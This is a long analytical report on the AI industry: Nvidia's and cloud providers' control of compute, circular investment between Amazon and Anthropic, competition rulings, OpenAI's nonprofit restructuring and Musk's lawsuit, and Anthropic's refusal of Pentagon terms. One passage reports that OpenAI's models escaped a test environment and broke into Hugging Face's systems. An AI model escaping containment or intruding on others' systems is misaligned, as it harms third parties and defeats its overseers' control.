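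Nvidia's position is strong but less secure than its 2023 share of the GPU market suggests. That share excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing power is nearer 60%. Google's own chips make up almost four-fifths of its computing capacity. Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. Its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, largely because of American export controls. Companies can therefore replace Nvidia, but those that have done so were already very large or were protected from Nvidia by government restrictions.

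A company without its own data centres has to commit to paying for computing capacity years in advance, as Anthropic has done. Its compute commitments total $900.9 billion and run to 2045, with about half falling before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Of its commitments, it owes at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic owns very little of what it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun came to $321 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

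Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend on them less, Anthropic has begun leasing its own chips and paying partners to house them. It also spreads its work across chips from four makers, using software that it says took years to build. A smaller developer would struggle to afford either precaution.

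### One dollar round the loop

Several of these suppliers also finance Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested $18 billion in the company, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. A single dollar might travel like this, if supplying a dollar's worth of computing costs Amazon 60 cents (an invented figure):

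1. Amazon pays Anthropic $1 for new shares.
2. Anthropic pays the dollar back to Amazon for computing. Amazon records $1 of cloud revenue.
3. Amazon spends 60 cents on chips, buildings and electricity to supply the computing, and records a profit of 40 cents.
4. Anthropic uses the computing to build or run a model and sells access to it. If sales grow, investors value Anthropic more highly, and Amazon records a gain on its shares as well.

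By the end of the third step, Amazon has reported a dollar of revenue and owns shares that cost it a dollar, although only 60 cents has left the company and no outside customer has paid anyone. The gains in the fourth step can be large. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the value of its shares and a major cloud customer at the same time.

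The loop explains less of the AI boom than its critics sometimes imply. Amazon's $18 billion would cover only about 16% of what Anthropic has promised Amazon. Forlini lists another $15 billion in possible Amazon financing, which would raise the share to only 30% even if none of it overlaps with the $18 billion. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. But some of those customers come through the suppliers. Cloud companies' online marketplaces produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

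Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, leases chips to Anthropic, which owes it rent every quarter. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that rent as notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, added to the debt each quarter, so a dollar of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56. Broadcom gets a very large customer but has to trust that Anthropic will be able to pay.

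Sellers in other industries also lend to their customers, and the practice isn't inherently suspect. The money helped Anthropic challenge Google, which it could hardly have done with its own revenue. But it also gives suppliers some influence over which challengers grow. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted from the published contract. A newcomer that no cloud company wants to sponsor would have to find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere and compete with companies whose suppliers want them to succeed.

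### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied these arrangements when they were smaller. In January 2025 its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, based on documents it had ordered the companies to hand over. The cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers' revenue or profits, rights to be consulted, and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it harder for their partner developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

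Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has looked at five deals and blocked none of them.

| Deal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and the French developer Mistral | May 2024, no merger to review | Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral's policy |
| Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff | September 2024, cleared | The hiring counted as a merger, but was unlikely to reduce competition much |
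| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, no merger to review | Anthropic's British business was too small to meet the legal thresholds |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, no merger to review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, no merger to review | Microsoft had material influence from 2019, but had not gone on to take control |

Of these decisions, only the one on Inflection was about the effect on competition. In the other four cases the CMA decided that its merger powers did not apply, so those decisions do not show that the partnerships are harmless, although they are sometimes cited as proof of it. In the Microsoft and OpenAI case, the CMA warned that the outcome was not a finding that the partnership raised no concerns. Merger law depends on identifying a moment when one company gains influence or control over another. There may be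 no such moment when a supplier invests, lends and sells computing under several contracts.

The European Commission ran into the same limits. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. It stopped pursuing the Inflection deal after the EU's highest court ruled that national authorities could not refer deals to it that they had no power to review. Since then it has turned from mergers to how dominant companies behave. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the extra duties that EU law places on digital "gatekeepers". The following month it began investigating Meta for shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and Google for using publishers' work in its AI services. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order a temporary halt to the WhatsApp policy.

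In September 2025 the American judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Without that order, Google might have been able to pay phone makers to carry Gemini and no other assistant, much as it had paid to be the default search engine.

### Many models on a few companies' chips

Models are the layer most open to new entrants, at least for those whose models are a few months behind the leaders'. Dozens of developers are active, some with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, and customers can switch between them. Far fewer developers are at the frontier. The American start-ups that have reached it since OpenAI had exceptional backers. Elon Musk backed xAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Companies can also decide who uses their best models. The OECD worries that restricted releases, such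 as that of Anthropic's Mythos, give the companies chosen to use the model an unfair advantage over their rivals.

Chips and cloud computing are much harder to enter. CoreWeave and SpaceX have both become suppliers to frontier developers, but the five largest owners of compute still increased their share by eight percentage points in less than two years. Anyone can rent a model and launch an application in a few weeks, but reaching users is harder when Google, Apple, Microsoft or Meta controls the phone, office software or messaging service they already use. European and American authorities have done more to keep this route to users open than any other part of the market.

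In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) predicted that the industry would become less competitive because large companies control computing power, data, models and distribution. A few companies have since gained a larger share of computing power, as his prediction would suggest, but the number of developers has also grown, which is evidence against it. He also warns that even many companies can form a "digital monoculture" if they all build nearly the same thing. His historical example is AT&T, whose Bell Labs invented the answering machine and the speakerphone. With no serious rival, AT&T kept both off the market for fear of harming its telephone business. Other companies turned many of Bell Labs' discoveries into products only after a 1956 legal settlement made AT&T license its patents.

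Many AI models already run on compute owned by a few companies. This can continue as long as the owners earn more by renting out their chips than by keeping them, which for now they often do. SpaceX has its own frontier laboratory, yet it rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor. But scarcity raised the hourly price of a GPU by about 30% in the first half of 2026, and an owner that expects its own models to become very valuable has less reason to rent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could probably survive losing one supplier because it has others, but a start-up with a single cloud contract on similar terms might have to find another within three months or close.

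## How OpenAI's nonprofit control changed as it raised money

OpenAI has tested for longer than any other frontier company whether controls meant to protect its mission survive financial pressure. It began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. In between, its leaders twice changed its structure so that investors could earn more, and once proposed ending the nonprofit's control.

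### A charity that needed billions

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at many tasks, benefits all of humanity. Musk gave $38 million in the early years but stopped donating directly in 2017. By then, training large models was becoming too expensive for a charity.

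In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could receive a share of its profits up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any profits beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

The cap addressed the worry that if AGI made one company as rich as a large country, its shareholders would keep most of that wealth. Under the cap, they would receive a fixed maximum, and a charity would hold the rest for everyone else.

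### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's directors could also dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. He was back by 22 November, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and investors had pressed for his return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him then left the board.

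Legally, nobody could overrule the board. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Microsoft had also agreed to invest another $10 billion that year and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power.

The independent review attributed the conflict to a breakdown in trust rather than a disagreement about safety or finances, so it was not purely a contest between the mission and money. Still, if a board had wanted to stop a profitable release, the same staff and investors could have made the same threats.

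### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business but kept a shareholding and done charitable work. Investors wanted OpenAI to restructure. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round, the terms allowed the round to shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

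Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, which she coordinated with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all and the business would become a public benefit corporation beneath it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They have an obvious reason to claim credit, and OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Musk and a public campaign against the plan. But it is fairly clear that the nonprofit kept control because people outside the company objected.

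The restructuring, which made it easier for OpenAI to raise money, took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake that Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That commitment is nearly twice the value of the Foundation's stake.

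### What the nonprofit exchanged for its shares

The restructuring abolished the profit cap, which could leave the nonprofit with less money. As a simplified example, suppose investors put in $10 billion, are paid before the nonprofit, and can receive at most ten times their investment, or $100 billion. If the company turns out to be worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets the remaining $900 billion. A 26% shareholding in the same company would be worth $260 billion.

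| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares if the company is worth less than about $135 billion, and better with the cap if it is worth more. The gap is widest if the company becomes enormously valuable, the outcome the cap was meant for.

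OpenAI's real terms were more complicated. Different investors had different caps, employees also held capped claims, and the caps limited payments over many years rather than a share of the company's market value. Investors had also put in far more than $10 billion, and each new dollar they invested added to the claims to be paid before the nonprofit's.

Whether the nonprofit lost money by the exchange depends on what cap on returns later investors would have accepted, and some might have refused any cap. If OpenAI had raised the $110 billion of February 2026 under the old structure with a tenfold cap, the new investors alone could have claimed the first $1.1 trillion. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by June, so on paper the nonprofit would have had nothing. With a threefold cap, the new investors could have claimed $330 billion, leaving up to $522 billion for the nonprofit and earlier investors.

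OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind in an expensive race, according to The Decoder (2026). OpenAI also argues that the restructuring gave the Foundation usable resources. The Foundation can sell its shares or borrow against them, whereas a residual claim might have paid nothing for decades. OpenAI said the Foundation would receive additional shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. This would restore some of the Foundation's lost claim on the most extreme outcomes.

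Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that, according to a tax filing, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. This made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. It had started the year with about $14 million on hand.

That comparison makes the gain look larger than it was. At the start of 2025 the nonprofit also controlled OpenAI and had a claim on everything above the caps, and the $14 million included neither. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, and Bonta agreed not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. But a fair price for the claim is hard to establish, because so much of its value came from the small chance that OpenAI would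 become worth many trillions.

New investment has since reduced the Foundation's share. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) puts the company's value at $730 billion before the $110 billion investment, so the new investors bought about 13% of the company (110/840). Unless the Foundation received more shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22.6%. At that price the stake was worth about $190 billion, so its value had risen despite the dilution.

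### What the attorneys general obtained

The Foundation's control does not depend on how much of the company it owns. It holds special Class N shares that carry the right to appoint the company's directors, and new funding rounds do not dilute that right. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records this and OpenAI's other promises to the state. Delaware secured a similar set. These are the main ones:

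| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Lasts while the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, which its board may give up |
| Mission | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and cannot change it without the nonprofit's written approval | "Benefits all of humanity" is open to many readings |
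| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count |
| Releases | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee's members are part-time directors |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, at least one other director sit only on the nonprofit's board | All the others may sit on both boards |
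| Resources | The company gives the nonprofit reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge | The detailed contract is not public |
| Reporting | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The agreement does not specify the contents |
| State oversight | Company leaders meet California officials quarterly, and the state gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto |

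OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, to continue reducing risks to teenagers, and to have a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The California agreement has no expiration date, and neither side can end it alone.

The rule on safety decisions is the most unusual, because it suspends a public benefit corporation's usual balancing of interests. If a three-month delay would cost $6 billion, as in the earlier example about Anthropic, OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore that cost. However, someone still has to decide whether an issue is a safety issue, and a director could call a release date a commercial matter and then consider the money.

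Unlike Anthropic's structure, OpenAI's also has an outside enforcer. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, and could take the Foundation to court if it neglected its mission. The 21-day notice gives officials time to prepare a case before a change takes effect. But attorneys general have many other duties and may know little about what happens inside the company between meetings.

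### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's board has 11 members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page by critics of the restructuring, nine of them also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board.

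This overlap weakens the nonprofit's control in practice. If Kolter and Christiano wanted to replace the company's directors, they would need four more votes for a majority of the nonprofit's 11 directors, and all four would have to come from people who sit on the company's board. The states required annual training in which directors who serve on both boards learn to put the mission before private interests, but they did not require separate boards.

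Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Their companies are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. It says that Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI. These ties do not prove that anyone made a bad decision, but OpenAI's agreement with California lets the company's own board judge whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

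Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. That claim now looks too strong, because Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally requested model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or at what cost, so it is hard to tell whether the committee was overruling the company or completing its own procedures.

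Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reviewed in September whether OpenAI had kept each promise. It found that OpenAI had kept most of them, or presumed so for lack of evidence, but it doubted that the committee had enough help to do its job. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but there was no public sign that it had hired anyone to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

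In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures of the same kind. The committee can halt a release, but it may have little effect on internal training and testing unless someone tells it about them.

Christiano may help with this, since he can judge technical evidence that most directors cannot. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside.

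The critics disagree about whether OpenAI has weakened the mission itself. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses it of quietly dropping references to safety from its mission statement, while *Not For Private Gain* rates the promise to keep the mission unchanged as met. Their assessments may be based on different texts, because the agreements protect the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and an organisation can describe its mission differently elsewhere.

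### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had used money he gave to a charity to build a business for private gain. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping. He asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and redirect about $150 billion to a charitable trust. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, or roughly $3,500 for every dollar he gave.

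The trial lasted three weeks and produced conflicting evidence about the founders' early intentions. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes a journal Brockman kept at the time, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out of it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

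Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. Musk said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. In both accounts, the founders were discussing a for-profit company within a few years of starting the charity, and they quarreled at least partly over who would own and control it. This evidence makes it harder to believe that anyone in the dispute was defending a purely charitable OpenAI, but it does not settle whether Musk's donations came with enforceable conditions, which OpenAI's lawyers denied.

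The jury never reached that question. Musk had three years to bring his claim for breach of trust, and he filed the case in federal court in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had ended in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. (Not For Private Gain attributes their removal to the later restructuring.) On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late.

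The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the finding substantive rather than technical, saying it meant Musk had waited until he could use his claims against a competitor. That may fairly describe Musk's conduct, but no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises.

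Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury decided when the time limit ran out, which is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Even if Musk won an appeal, the result would probably be another trial rather than a finding that he was right.

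### Preparing to sell shares

Three weeks after the verdict, on 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers for a stock-market listing. It had not decided on a date, and Dina reported in July that it was considering a 2027 listing. Altman had called a listing the "most likely path" because OpenAI needed so much capital. The analyst Nate Elliott said in the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) that OpenAI had few other places to find that money.

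A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because public shareholders cannot appoint the company's directors as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. But California's agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares, and nine of the board's members also have duties to the company. If investors offered a much higher price for a company without nonprofit control, those nine would have to consider the interests of both the Foundation and the company. The Foundation would probably have to notify California 21 days before giving up the shares. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

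Days after the filing, news emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. New York's subpoena asked for records on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health and consumer data, and the treatment of children and older people, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The inquiry is mainly about consumer protection, so it could lead to penalties or new rules for ChatGPT without changing the nonprofit's control.

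Other inquiries bear more directly on who controls OpenAI and for whose benefit. The House Oversight Committee is investigating Altman's business interests, and ten state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to examine them before any stock listing. California is investigating the Hugging Face incident. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

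### Whether capital wore down the mission

The argument that raising money weakened the nonprofit's control rests largely on the direction of change. In 2015 no investor had a claim on OpenAI's profits. From 2019 investors had a capped claim, and since 2025 the claim has had no cap. Most of the directors who dismissed the chief executive lost their own seats. The strongest evidence is the 2024 plan, because OpenAI's leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control and gave up the idea only under outside pressure. On this reading, the controls meant to protect the mission held only where a public official had the power to insist on them.

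The opposite reading is that OpenAI could not have pursued its mission without the money. A charity with complete control of a laboratory that had fallen far behind would have had little influence on how AGI turned out. Instead, the Foundation appoints the directors of one of the leading companies and has more assets than the Gates Foundation. Senator Chris Coons praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Coons represents Delaware, which has an interest in attracting companies, but his argument is reasonable.

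The OpenAI Foundation has so far done less good than might be expected from its wealth. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% a year, but the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation. Its slowness is partly understandable, since it made its first full-time hires only in March and most of its wealth is in shares that do not yet trade publicly.

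Both readings can be partly right, because the nonprofit's claim on extreme profits became much weaker while its formal control survived. It is harder to know whether the Foundation would use that control at its own expense. Like the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the OpenAI Foundation now relies on its company's success to fund its work. A safety decision that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice what it planned to give away in a year. The company's charter requires directors to ignore such losses to shareholders when they decide about safety. Outsiders will have almost no record for judging whether directors do so until OpenAI explains the two delays that Kolter described.

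## Whether companies give up revenue for safety when the two conflict

A charter can allow directors to put safety ahead of profit, but only their decisions show whether they do. Good evidence would be a decision that visibly cost the company money, that a purely profit-driven company would not have made, and that the company did not later reverse.

It is hard to establish that a company has given up money for safety, because a reputation for caution is itself worth money. Suppose a company refuses, on safety grounds, a contract that would have earned $200 million in profit. If the publicity brings in $300 million of profit from other customers, a company that cared only about money would have done the same. If it brings in $50 million, the company has given up $150 million. Outsiders usually see the lost contract but not the extra business, so they can't tell the two cases apart.

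A careless company could also give up revenue to gain the same reputation. If looking careful is worth $500 million, it would give up as much as that, so only a larger sacrifice would distinguish a sincere company. A sacrifice that a company meant to keep private would be even better evidence, but outsiders seldom learn of those. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested may be an example.

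What managers expected when they decided also matters. A company that expected to lose $10 million but lost $1 billion may just have misjudged the situation.

Two conditions must hold before a weakened safety promise suggests that a company put money ahead of safety. Keeping the promise must have been likely to cost the company money, and the company's stated reason must not explain the change equally well.

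### Lévesque's comparison of three companies

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a guest report for the AI Now Institute by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque, compares Alphabet (Google DeepMind's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say they want to benefit humanity, but their legal structures differ. Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI went from a charity to a capped-profit company and then to a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. If legal structure mattered much, the three should behave differently when profit and mission conflict.

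Lévesque compares the structures with what the companies have done and concludes that they all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". The explanation is again the need to keep raising money, which gives companies little reason to pursue a public goal that would hurt their finances. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced the report, says these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure" and predicts that stock-market listings will weaken the missions further.

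This fits an older theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal protection. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its mission. In a separate legal study, Weiss (2026) is also sceptical of appointing outsiders to protect a mission, because they often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to founders and investors.

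Three companies are a small sample, and they differ in how they earn money as well as in legal structure. The comparison also includes no company without a professed public mission.

The number of conflicts examined probably matters more than the number of companies. Suppose that each of three companies chose safety in one conflict out of four. Someone who looked at one conflict per company would have a 42% chance of finding no decisions for safety (0.75³). With four conflicts per company, that chance would fall to about 3% (0.75¹²) if the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same managers are not really independent, so twelve decisions would be weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

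The comparison can support the claim that structuring a company around a mission does not guarantee that its decisions will serve that mission. The claim that companies always choose money over mission when the two conflict is much stronger, and a single clear counterexample would refute it.

Lévesque wants civil society groups to hold companies to their missions, and expects stock market listings to give these groups new ways to do so, including shareholder activism. Campaigners can buy shares, question managers and propose resolutions. They could not outvote Anthropic's founders or appoint OpenAI's directors, so this would work mainly through publicity.

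Securities law requires listed companies to disclose more than private ones and lets investors sue over misleading statements. If a company told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities but skipped the tests, shareholders could sue if the share price fell when the truth came out. But the damages would go to investors who lost money, not to anyone the model had harmed. The threat of such lawsuits could also lead companies to promise less.

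### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The most promising counterexample is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department. The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". It enforced these limits through its contracts and through safeguards built into the models, Fortune (2026) reported.

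Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept. The company refused on the 26th.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported military uses of AI in general and said Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But he argued that current systems were not reliable enough to run weapons without human control. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could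 combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, DW reported. If so, Anthropic's limits would barely have restricted the Pentagon. But Parnell also objected on principle, saying in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

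President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, a label the government had normally applied to suppliers linked to adversaries such as China. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had also said defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replied that the formal designation covered only the contractors' work on defence contracts.

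Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked parts of the designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

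The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Samuel Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

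The practical effect is narrower than Trump's order suggested. Anthropic is excluded from Pentagon contracts, and contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work, but other agencies still use its models, according to TechSpot.

### What the refusal cost and who else would have made it

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work might be at risk. He put the possible loss across the whole business at "multiple billions of dollars", as quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Anthropic's lawyer said more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing and a financial company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, ArcaMax reported.

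A company suing over lost business has a reason to give a high estimate of its losses. Lévesque, citing Anthropic's prospectus, puts the company's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. A loss of $500 million would be about 1.5% of that, and a loss of $3 billion about 9%. Nobody can observe what revenue would have been without the dispute, but the company kept growing. Nolan reported that Anthropic still warned investors in the prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

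The commercial explanation is that Anthropic expected to make back whatever revenue it lost by refusing. The refusal won praise from the public and some of Anthropic's staff, and within days the Claude app topped Apple's US download chart. Anthropic markets itself to businesses as cautious, so publicly giving in might have damaged its brand. It may also have thought the Pentagon was bluffing.

Two facts count against this. First, Parnell had publicly threatened before the deadline to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company knew that more than one contract was at stake. Second, its rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's demands, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its deal within hours of Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI said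 that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had refused.

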